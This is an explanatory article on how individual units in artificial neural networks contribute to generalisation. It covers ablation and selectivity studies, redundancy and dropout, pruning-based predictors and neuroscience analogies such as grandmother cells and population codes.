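# How individual neurons contribute to generalisation in neural networks: accounts drawn from neuroscience

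## What does it mean for one neuron to contribute to generalisation?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many small calculations, called neurons, arranged in layers. A network generalises when it performs correctly on data it was not trained on, and researchers study how each neuron affects that performance. They borrow much of their vocabulary, and several of their experiments, from neuroscience, where people have argued since the 1960s over how much the activity of a single brain cell can explain.

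Each small calculation in the network is called a unit. In the most common design, a unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.5, weights of 0.6 and −0.4 and a constant of 0.1, the sum is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the unit's activity is 0.5. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A unit corresponds loosely to a brain cell and a weight to the strength of a synapse, so many papers call units "neurons". Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, slide one small set of weights across the whole picture to produce a grid of activities called a feature map. Researchers generally count the whole map as one unit.

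### The generalisation gap and why it is a puzzle

Training repeatedly measures a network's errors on labelled examples and adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces them. To find out whether the trained network generalises, researchers test it on a set of examples held back from training. A network that labels 98 of 100 training pictures correctly and 90 of 100 new ones has a generalisation gap of 8 percentage points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) formally defines the gap as $|L_D - L_S|$, where $L_S$ is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong and $L_D$ is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn new example wrong. Test error only estimates $L_D$. The gap can also mislead on its own, because a network that guesses blindly on both sets has a gap of about zero.

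Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of machine learning, ties the gap between training and test performance to capacity, which is roughly the variety of labellings that a class of models can fit. If a class cannot fit every labelling, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern. Large networks seem to have far too much capacity for this argument, and *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how much they have. The experiment trained a small version of the image classifier Inception on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The network was trained first on the true labels, then on random ones. It had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for every training image.

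| Labels in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 points |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 points |

The network fitted all the random training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes gives, because random labels contain no pattern to learn. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels, without settings tuned for the task.

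Training is not limited to a small subset of the functions that a network could express, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. If it were, training error on the random labels would have been high, and it was not. The usual precautions against overfitting do not explain the good result on true labels either. Neither run in the table used them, and adding weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75% to 86.03%. According to newer explanations, training favours the simplest of the many networks that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem they know of connects the simplicity of an individual model with its generalisation, so the good result remains unexplained.

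The two Inception networks have the same layers, number of parameters and training procedure, but their parameters ended up with different values. The reason only one of them generalises must therefore lie in those values and in what the units do with them. This is a good reason to look inside the networks, though the difference may not be visible in any single unit.

The network with random labels has memorised, meaning that it has fitted particular examples without a rule that carries over to new ones. Memorisation has no agreed formal definition, so Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, defined it as whatever networks do when they train on noise, and asked whether networks behave the same way on real data. They trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified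 each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples consistently right or consistently wrong. With noise, the examples differed much less in how often they were misclassified. They think networks first learn simple patterns, which some examples fit and others do not, and memorise later.

"Memorising network" and "generalising network" are convenient names for extremes, since one network can both memorise and generalise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks fitted every wrong label and still learned the signal that remained in the right ones. Even a network trained only on random labels can learn something useful about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training can help with a later task, but can hurt under other conditions.

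### Tuning and lesions

Physiologists have long had two ways to find out what a cell does. One is to record its activity while varying what the animal sees or does, which shows the cell's tuning, meaning what it responds to and how strongly. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used this method to find cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place. The other way is to make a lesion, meaning to damage the tissue, and see what the animal can no longer do.

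Tuning measurements and lesions both carry over to artificial networks, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) describe in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. To measure tuning, researchers run the test images through the network and record every unit's activity. The counterpart of a lesion is ablation, in which they hold a unit's activity at a fixed value, usually zero, and measure accuracy again. Both methods also apply to a single direction, which means the activity of one unit or a fixed weighted sum of units' activities (for example, 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another). The broader term is useful because the information a network learns need not align with individual units.

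Some units have tuning that a person can name at a glance. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, contrast the "cat neuron", active for cats and for nothing else, with "confusing" ones that respond to a burger, a giraffe and a house. To put a number on the contrast, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from systems neuroscience. They average a unit's activity over the test images of each class, then take the highest class mean, $\mu_{max}$, and the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

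$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

The index is 0 for a unit with the same mean activation for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. If a unit's means are 0.8 for cats and 0.2 each for dogs, ships and trucks, the other three classes average 0.2, so the index is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. If the means are instead 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the top class has a mean of 0.5 and the other three average 0.167, so the index is 0.333 / 0.667 = 0.5.

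By this measure the cat unit is more selective. But if every image produces exactly its class mean and the four classes are equally common, we can also calculate how much each unit's activity reveals about the class, in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, and two bits identify one of the four classes. A third unit with graded means makes the problem clearer.

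| Class means (cat, dog, ship, truck) | Selectivity index | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.81 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.33 | 2 bits |

Mutual information, in the table's last column, ranks the units in exactly the reverse order of the index. The second unit separates animals from vehicles and the third identifies every class, and both score lower on the index as a result. Real activities are noisy, and noise would blur the third unit's four close levels first, so the example overstates how informative that unit would be in practice. Even so, Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class scores low on the index, and they repeated their analyses with mutual information. The index also counts only preferences for the classes in the dataset, so a unit with a sharp preference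 for vertical edges may score near zero because every class contains vertical edges.

### From the grandmother cell to the population

Neuroscientists have long entertained the idea that a single cell might be the right level of explanation. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed five "dogmas" about neurons and perception in *Single Units and Sensation*. One was that understanding nervous function requires looking at the interactions between cells, and at nothing coarser or finer. Another was that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.

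Jerome Lettvin had already caricatured this position in a 1969 lecture at MIT. He told his students about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon who treats Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, by finding and cutting out the brain cells that encode his mother, and who then moves on to grandmother cells. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) recounts the story and notes that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed something similar at about the same time, under the name "gnostic units". Lettvin's story depends on the assumption that tuning and lesions identify the same cells, so that the cells that respond to Portnoy's mother are also the ones whose loss removes her from his mind.

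Barwich regards the grandmother cell as a failed idea because it was too vague to explain anything, though no experiment refuted it. Nobody had settled whether the cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general, or whether it should respond to her voice and perfume as well as her face. Roy (2020), in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, disputes that verdict. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Jeffrey Bowers's strict definition, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, requires that the cell code for one familiar thing and not contribute directly to representing anything else. Recording alone could hardly establish the second requirement.

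The most famous candidate came from recordings in patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains. One neuron fired at different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. It also fired at Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not at Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt, as *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts. The recordings did not show that it was the only cell of its kind. Experimenters can show a patient only so many pictures, which limits what any such finding can mean. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 neurons responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the matching written name. According to the study, any of the unresponsive neurons might have qualified if the right concept had been tested.

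The rival account is the population code, in which the pattern across many cells carries the information. *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* explains that individual neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys have a preferred direction of arm movement, but that computing where the arm is about to go requires pooling many of them. One good reason to expect such codes is that a single neuron's response to the same stimulus varies a good deal from one presentation to the next, and in the visual cortex it correlates only weakly with what the animal decides, according to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*. Another is that a population code can represent more things with the same number of cells. Ten on-off cells can represent ten things if each thing needs its own cell, but 1,024 if each pattern can mean something different.

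Population codes can also help with generalisation. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* describes imaginary neurons that each stand for an archetypal face and respond more strongly the more a new face resembles it. Together, they produce a usable pattern the first time a stranger's face appears, whereas a code with one cell per face would have no cell for the stranger. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) similarly would not expect a one-cell-per-concept scheme to generalise efficiently to new but related input. This is an expectation rather than a measured result, and it concerns an extreme case. It would not apply to a population whose neurons are all fairly selective.

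### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Single neurons are easier to study in artificial networks than in brains. A researcher can record every unit's response to any input, read every connection, and remove and restore units one at a time. Barrett and colleagues add that the network's whole history is available, including every training example and the learning rule that set its weights. In brains, silencing one chosen cell has long been difficult, although methods that control neurons with light may change this. A brain can also keep adapting after an injury. In an ablation experiment on an artificial network, the parameters usually stay frozen, so the measured loss in performance reflects the unit's removal without any later recovery.

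Biological neurons and artificial units work differently. Neurons communicate in brief electrical spikes, while ordinary units pass on numbers. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the final error to calculate how each parameter should change. Barrett and colleagues regard this as biologically implausible, though they cite work that tries to narrow the difference. Brains also have to save energy, whereas artificial networks have to fit into a computer's memory. A result about units is therefore only a hypothesis about neurons until researchers test it in biological tissue. Researchers have complete access to artificial networks and still cannot fully explain why they generalise, so better recording equipment alone is unlikely to explain why brains do.

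### Response, loss and necessity

Someone who says that a unit "matters" may mean that it responds to something recognisable, that the network does worse without it, or that the network could not have learned the task without forming it. These claims need different evidence, and a toy network shows that one can be true when another is false.

Suppose a network has two units. Unit A is the cat unit from the table, with an activity of 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else. Unit Z has an activity of 0.5 for every image, so its selectivity is 0 and its tuning makes it look unimportant. The network answers "cat" when A − Z is above zero. Cats give 0.3 and other images give −0.3, so it is always right. If Z is removed, every image gives a positive number and the network classifies everything as a cat. If the network instead has an exact copy of A and uses A + copy − Z, cats give 1.1 and other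 images give −0.1. Removing A then returns the values to 0.3 and −0.3, and every answer is still correct. A has become dispensable through redundancy, the presence of the same information elsewhere, but removing Z would still make the network classify every image as a cat.

Measuring a unit's contribution to generalisation also requires checking whether its removal lowers training accuracy, test accuracy or both. Suppose a network scores 100% in training and 86% on the test set. Removing one unit brings the scores to 94% and 86%, and removing another instead brings them to 92% and 78%. The first unit was helping only with memorised examples, while the second was doing something that carries over to new data. Removing the second unit lowers test accuracy by 8 points but leaves the generalisation gap at 14 points, so a study that reports only the gap, or only training accuracy, would miss its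 contribution to generalisation.

Ablating a unit in a trained network cannot show whether the task requires such a unit. The network's other parameters have adjusted to the unit during training, so that network may depend on it even if another could generalise equally well without one. Testing whether the task requires the unit means training a new network under conditions that prevent it from forming, then comparing test accuracy. If the new network does just as well, the unit was one of several workable solutions.

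## Do networks that generalise rely less on single units?

Among the small networks that researchers have tested, those that generalise well usually lose less accuracy when their units are silenced at random. Ari Morcos, David Barrett, Neil Rabinowitz and Matthew Botvinick of the AI laboratory DeepMind reported this pattern in 2018. Morcos and Barrett told general readers that networks which generalise better are "harder to break". Later experiments have found similar correlations, but have also given reasons to doubt that low reliance on single units makes a network generalise.

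### Cumulative ablation

Silencing one unit in a large network often changes almost nothing, so Morcos and colleagues silenced more and more units until none were left. This procedure, cumulative ablation, works as follows:

1. Put the units in a random order.
2. Clamp the first unit's activity to zero for every input and measure the network's accuracy.
3. Leave that unit at zero, clamp the next one as well, and measure again. Continue to the end of the list without any retraining.
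4. Plot accuracy against the share of units silenced, and calculate the area under the curve.

They repeated this with ten random orders, because a single order might happen to start with an unusually important unit. Here are invented results for two networks that sort images into ten classes:

| Share of units silenced | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
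| Network A | 100% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 60% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Network B | 100% | 80% | 45% | 20% | 12% | 10% | 0.42 |

Both networks start at 100% accuracy and end at 10%, the same as guessing. The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring accuracies, each multiplied by the width of the step (0.2). Network A has the larger area, so it relies less on any particular unit.

These curves show training accuracy, because networks trained on random labels do no better than chance on test data. A large area under a curve therefore does not identify the units that help with new data.

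In the CIFAR-10 networks, clamping a unit to its average activity did considerably more damage than clamping it to zero, although it sounds gentler. Morcos and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps many units are at zero for most images, so later layers have adapted to zeros and rarely receive the average value. Morcos and colleagues clamped units to zero in all their other experiments. The height of a curve depends on this choice, so it only makes sense to compare curves that use the same kind of clamping.

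### Random labels, noise and 200 similar networks

Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of some fraction of the training images to produce networks that had memorised to different degrees. They trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. In all three cases, networks trained on shuffled labels lost training accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on true labels. However, a network with more shuffled labels was not always more fragile than one with fewer.

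The cumulative ablation experiments covered every unit for MNIST, but only the feature maps in the last three layers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because a separate experiment that silenced units one at a time found that single units mattered most in the early layers, which the cumulative curves for the two larger networks leave out.

Ablation also tests only directions that line up with individual units. To test other directions, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all the units at once in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, scaling it to how much each unit's activity normally varied. The networks that had memorised random labels again lost more accuracy. Their fragility is therefore not specific to individual units, and "reliance on single directions" describes it better than "reliance on single units". *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units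 in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) supports this conclusion, since removing a unit reduced overall accuracy only slightly more than removing a random combination of units.

These experiments compare extremes, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. The five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, the networks fell into clusters, and the area under the ablation curve jumped between clusters instead of changing smoothly with generalisation error. They thought this might reflect the limited set of solutions that training had found. Within clusters, networks that generalised better still tended to be more robust.

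These 200 networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data and their learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, though people sometimes describe them as identical. Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate to get a wide range of generalisation. The learning rate might affect generalisation and robustness separately, in which case the two would correlate even if neither influenced the other.

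### Predicting generalisation without a test set

If robustness to ablation correlates with generalisation, a researcher could use it to choose between networks without setting aside labelled data for testing. Morcos and colleagues tried this in two small experiments.

One concerned early stopping, which means ending training before the network starts to overfit. In an MNIST network, the area under the ablation curve began to fall at the same point in training at which the test loss (a graded measure of error) diverged from the training loss. In a CIFAR-10 network, the area and the test loss had a rank correlation of −0.728 over the course of training, where −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because successive snapshots of one network are not independent, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be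 correlated.

The other experiment concerned the choice of training settings. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update). The rank correlation between the area and test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area:

| The chosen setting was | Picked by area | Picked blindly from 48 |
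|---|---|---|
| the best | 13% of the time | 2% |
| among the best five | 83% | 10% |
| among the best ten | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was about 1 percentage point below the best available network's. This would be useful in practice if it held more widely, but according to the paper, that remained to be shown on more complicated datasets.

### The description-length argument

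Morcos and colleagues gave a rough argument for why a network that memorises should depend more on single units. It uses description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of a model. A memorising network has to store something separate about each example, whereas a network that has found the pattern can store a rule. The memorising network therefore needs a longer description and uses more of its capacity and directions, so disturbing a random direction is more likely to affect something the network needs.

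The claim about storage is plausible. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. It suggests that the complexity of memorising grows with the size of the training set, while the complexity of the general rule stays constant. The rule is therefore the shorter description when there is enough data, but it may not be when there is very little. Morcos and colleagues say in a footnote that the argument also assumes memorising takes up a noticeable share of the network. If a huge network memorises a few images with a few units, random ablation will mostly miss those units.

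The bigger problem is that the argument accounts for how often ablation hits a useful unit but not for how much damage each hit does. Suppose a network has 100 units and 100 training images, and each unit stores the label of one image. Ablating any unit lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point. Suppose another network of the same size has learned a rule that needs only five units, each of which handles a fifth of the images, while the other 95 do nothing. A random ablation hits a useful unit only 5% of the time, but each hit lowers accuracy by 20 points. The average loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, the same as for the memorising network.

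The result changes if the 95 spare units hold copies. The network then has 20 units for each fifth of the images, and any one of them is enough, so silencing a single unit does no harm. Even with half of all the units silenced, the chance of losing all 20 copies for a given fifth is about one in a million. The argument therefore depends on whether networks that generalise fill their spare capacity with copies or leave it idle.

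There is good evidence that some networks do make copies. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer, just before the output, and silenced the rest. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 units in that layer, about 100 were enough to keep training accuracy near 100%. They call such a subset a clone. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) revisits this finding and counts the clones by dividing the layer's width by the size of the smallest clone, which gives about five for this network.

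The clones also help explain why wider networks generalise better. Once a subset of units is large enough to be a clone, its test error approaches a floor, and the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of units, so four times as many units halve it. Averaging independent noisy measurements reduces error at the same rate, and Doimo and colleagues conclude that a wide network in effect averages over its clones. The extra units copy existing features rather than fit accidents of the training data. But clones formed only when the network was trained with weight decay and for long enough to reach zero training error.

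Having copies of a unit does not guarantee robustness either. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) show why with a construction in *Frivolous Units*. Two identical units with output weights of 5 and −4 can replace a single unit with a weight of 1, and together they contribute what the original did, since 5 − 4 = 1. If one of them is silenced, the contribution becomes 5 or −4 times the unit's activity, and the output may be badly wrong even though the remaining unit carries the same information.

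Casper and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their width and weight initialisation. With one initialisation, wider networks were much more robust to random ablation. With another, they were only a little more robust, and their extra units tended to duplicate each other's activity. Test accuracy did not fall as width increased in either case. A designer can therefore change how robust a network is to ablation without a matching change in how well it generalises, which makes it harder to infer one from the other.

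### Why dropout protects only up to a point

Dropout is a standard way to reduce overfitting. It silences a random fraction of the units at each training step, so the network has to learn to work without them. Morcos and colleagues argued that a memorising network could withstand this by copying the same information across just enough units, even though dropout appears to train directly against reliance on single units.

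Suppose that a network with 300 units memorises 100 images, and that training silences 20% of the units at each step. With one unit per image, the network would lose about 20% of its answers each time. With three copies, it loses an image only if all three are silent, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. It therefore keeps 99.2% of its answers, and training gives it little reason to make a fourth copy. Another network of the same size has found five general features and holds 60 copies of each. If each unit has the same independent chance of being silenced, the networks keep the following shares of what they have stored:

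| Share of units silenced | Memorising network, 3 copies | Generalising network, 60 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in training) | 99.2% | 100% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 70% | 65.7% | 100% |
| 90% | 27.1% | 99.8% |

The two look alike at the level of damage used in training, and come apart beyond it.

To test the idea, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using both true and random labels. All the networks lost very little training accuracy when the share of silenced units was no larger than the dropout fraction. Soon after that point, the networks trained on random labels began to fail, while those trained on true labels held up much better. The networks trained on true labels were also about equally robust whichever dropout fraction was used in training, so if copies protected them, most of the copies probably did not come from dropout.

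Dropout did make memorising harder. With random labels, higher dropout fractions slowed training and worsened the final fit, as Arpit and colleagues had also found. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), a dropout rate of only 0.04 made a network generalise sooner when it would otherwise have memorised first. Such a low rate doesn't train a network to withstand the loss of half its units, so dropout's benefit is unlikely to depend on robustness to heavy damage.

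Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity using the average and spread over the current batch of examples, without silencing any units. Engineers introduced it to make training faster and more stable, but Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were also consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation than networks trained without it. The feature maps in the batch-normalised networks were typically less selective for particular classes and carried more mutual information about the class. The researchers also found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. Spreading information over many feature maps would make the network less dependent on each one, but the experiment does not establish that this caused the extra robustness.

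Damaging a network during training can improve its generalisation. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, permanently removed feature maps at intervals during training and let the network recover after each removal. They measured instability, the share of test accuracy lost immediately after a removal. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, instability is 20/80 = 0.25. Methods that caused more instability led to better final test accuracy, with correlations between stability and final accuracy of −0.73 in one network design and −0.43 in another. Setting the same weights to zero for only 50 batches, then letting them train again, worked about as well as removing them permanently.

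The networks that were disrupted more here generalised better, the opposite of the 2018 pattern, but the two results are compatible because the damage came at different times. Morcos and colleagues damaged finished networks, which had no chance to adjust, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues damaged networks that then continued training. Bartoldson's group thinks the damage acts like noise, which pushes the remaining units towards solutions that are robust to small changes. When pruning was already very disruptive, further disruption reduced accuracy. Because the group intervened in training, its evidence that disruption helps is stronger than a correlation among finished networks, but it does not show that robustness to ablation produces the better accuracy.

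### Random orders hide the worst case

Ablating units in random order measures how much a network depends on a typical unit. A network can do well on this measure and still have a few units it cannot work without, because a random order usually reaches them late. Some language models even have a single parameter, known as a super weight, whose removal ruins their output, and ablating a small random share of the parameters would almost never remove it.

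In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden units to output the product of three of its 40 inputs, each +1 or −1, without specifying which three. The network fitted its 1,000 training examples early, while its test accuracy was near chance. Its test accuracy jumped to 100% much later, a pattern known as grokking.

Merrill and colleagues then removed units in order of their incoming weights, smallest first, to find the fewest that still reproduced all the network's predictions. The network needed a large share of its units while it was memorising, but after it had generalised it needed only six in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. This fits the first half of the description-length argument well, since the general rule took far fewer units than memorising did.

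It fits the second half badly. This network can lose 99% of its units without changing a single prediction if the smallest are removed first. But if units are removed in random order, half of all orders will include at least one of the six important units in about the first 11%. Silencing those six could break the network. This is a toy case with an unusually compact rule, but it shows that a network can generalise perfectly while relying heavily on a handful of units.

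*Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) ranks the units of a layer by how active they are and ablates them in order twice, once starting with the least active and once with the most active. It then uses the two curves to estimate generalisation. The gap between the curves depends on how unevenly the network relies on its units, which averaging over random orders hides.

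### Later tests of the prediction

Later evidence supports the correlation that Morcos and colleagues found better than it supports their explanation. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) ran the closest later test in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, removing individual weights from 324 trained CIFAR-10 networks. Their measure, prunability, is the smallest fraction of its weights that a network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%.

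They also had a mathematical reason to expect a connection. Suppose that you can remove a random fraction $\alpha$ of the weights without raising the training loss much. By extending an existing theorem, they obtained a limit on the average generalisation gap of the pruned networks, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{average gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \log\frac{m}{\delta} + \log c}{2(m-1)}}$$

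$\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, $m$ is the number of training examples, and $c$ is the number of values of $\alpha$ that Kuhn and colleagues tried. With 50,000 examples, squared weights summing to 10,000, $\delta = 0.05$ and $c = 20$, the limit is about 22 percentage points if the network needs all its weights and about 7 if it can do without 90% of them. For many large networks the limit is too high to be informative, and the formula applies to the pruned networks rather than the original. Kuhn and colleagues therefore treat it as motivation rather than proof.

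They ranked the networks by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by generalisation gap. The scores below are rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The 2018 study used a different formula, so its scores are not directly comparable with these. Margins, in the last row, measure how far the training examples lie from the boundary where the network's answer changes.

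| Measure | All networks | Only dropout varies | Only depth varies | Only width varies | Only weight decay varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability, smallest weights first | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Prunability, random weights | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Margins | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0.65 means that prunability ranks about 82% of pairs of networks correctly, which is a good result for a measure that uses no test data. Margins do better, at about 90%. Most of prunability's success comes from networks that differ in their dropout rate. Dropout both trains a network to tolerate the loss of units and reduces overfitting, so it could produce the correlation even if prunability and generalisation have no direct connection. When only weight decay varied, prunability did not predict generalisation.

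Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether prunability still helped predict generalisation once they accounted for the training settings. It helped little (a score of 0.03, against 0.18 for margins), and they concluded that a direct causal connection between prunability and generalisation was somewhat less likely. In a separate set of networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, prunability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with test loss but only 0.13 with test error.

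Other researchers have adopted the area under the ablation curve as a test. *AL2* (2020) proposes a training method that limits the size of activities in the last layers, and compares areas to argue that the method helps. During one stretch of training, networks with and without the method performed about equally well, but the area was larger with it. This difference could be an early sign that the network without the method would overfit. It could equally mean that robustness changed and generalisation did not, and the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

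Disturbing the images may predict generalisation better than disturbing the units. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, blended pairs of training images in increasing proportions and plotted the fall in accuracy, much like a cumulative ablation curve. They tested this on 550 networks from a 2020 competition to predict generalisation gaps, covering eight combinations of dataset and design. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly.

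The best single score came from blending images of the same class and summarising the whole curve. On the competition's scale, where higher is better, it averaged 21.4, the same as the winning entry. A score based only on accuracy at one level of blending, an equal mix of two images, averaged 17.5, which supports measuring the whole curve rather than a single level of damage. However, random noise predicted generalisation less well than blending did, and the best version of the score differed between network designs. Schiff and colleagues have no theory of when their scores should work.

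In the most recent test, *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) followed one small network as it moved from memorising to generalising. They trained the network, which had 256 hidden units, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. At several points in training they froze the weights, silenced random units and measured test accuracy. After about 1,000 passes through the data, test accuracy had begun to rise, but silencing even a few units reduced it. By about 1,500 passes the network had generalised, and accuracy barely fell until more than 20% of the units were silenced. It fell substantially only at about 50%.

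So a rule can be fragile when a network first acquires it and become robust soon afterwards. But Salah and Yevick measured test accuracy, which is already so low in a network that has only memorised that damage can barely reduce it. Their curves therefore cannot show whether the memorised answers were more fragile than the rule that replaced them, which is what Morcos and colleagues claimed. Testing that claim would require plotting training accuracy under the same damage.

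## Are the most selective units the ones that matter?

A unit's selectivity for one class is a poor guide to how much accuracy the network loses overall when that unit is silenced, but a better guide to which classes are affected. Both findings date from 2018. Researchers have since questioned the experiment behind them, because silencing one unit at a time can miss a unit's contribution when other units duplicate it.

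### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues calculated a selectivity index for each unit in networks trained on true labels. The index is close to 1 if the unit responds to little except its preferred class. They then silenced the units one at a time and recorded the effect on the test loss. If selective units contributed most to classification, silencing them would increase the loss more than silencing other units.

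In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the less selective feature maps tended to matter more. On ImageNet, too, selective feature maps were no more important than unselective ones. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

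They also calculated the correlation separately for each layer of the convolutional networks. The early layers produced most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. This may be because early feature maps detect simple patterns such as edges, which help with every class. Such a map has low class selectivity, but the network can't easily do without it.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, but their correlation shows only that removing selective units from the CIFAR-10 networks tended to reduce performance less than removing unselective ones. If a unit were harmful, removing it would improve performance. They also warned that it could be misleading to study networks through their most selective units, for example by generating the image that excites a unit most. But they measured selectivity only for classes, and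 said that units selective for other features might behave differently.

### Damage to particular classes

Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and found a unit that responded to beds. Silencing it reduced overall test accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Silencing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, reduced accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

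Here are invented accuracies for a network that recognises 100 kinds of scene. One column shows the effect of silencing a unit for beds, and another the effect of silencing a general unit that helps a little with everything:

| Class | Intact network | Without the bed unit | Without the general unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 60% | 20% | 58% |
| Hotel room | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| Each of the other 98 | 60% | 60% | 58% |
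| Average | 60% | 59.4% | 58% |

Removing the general unit lowers average accuracy more than three times as much as removing the bed unit. But the largest drop in any single class is 20 times as big when the bed unit is removed. Morcos and colleagues measured average accuracy, so they could find little connection between selectivity and damage even if every selective unit were vital to its own class.

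This explanation works best when there are many classes. In the real bed example, the accuracy losses for youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, which is 0.1 points when averaged over 365 classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if removing a unit took one class from 90% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by 9 points. An effect that large would still show in the average, so averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the negative correlation on CIFAR-10.

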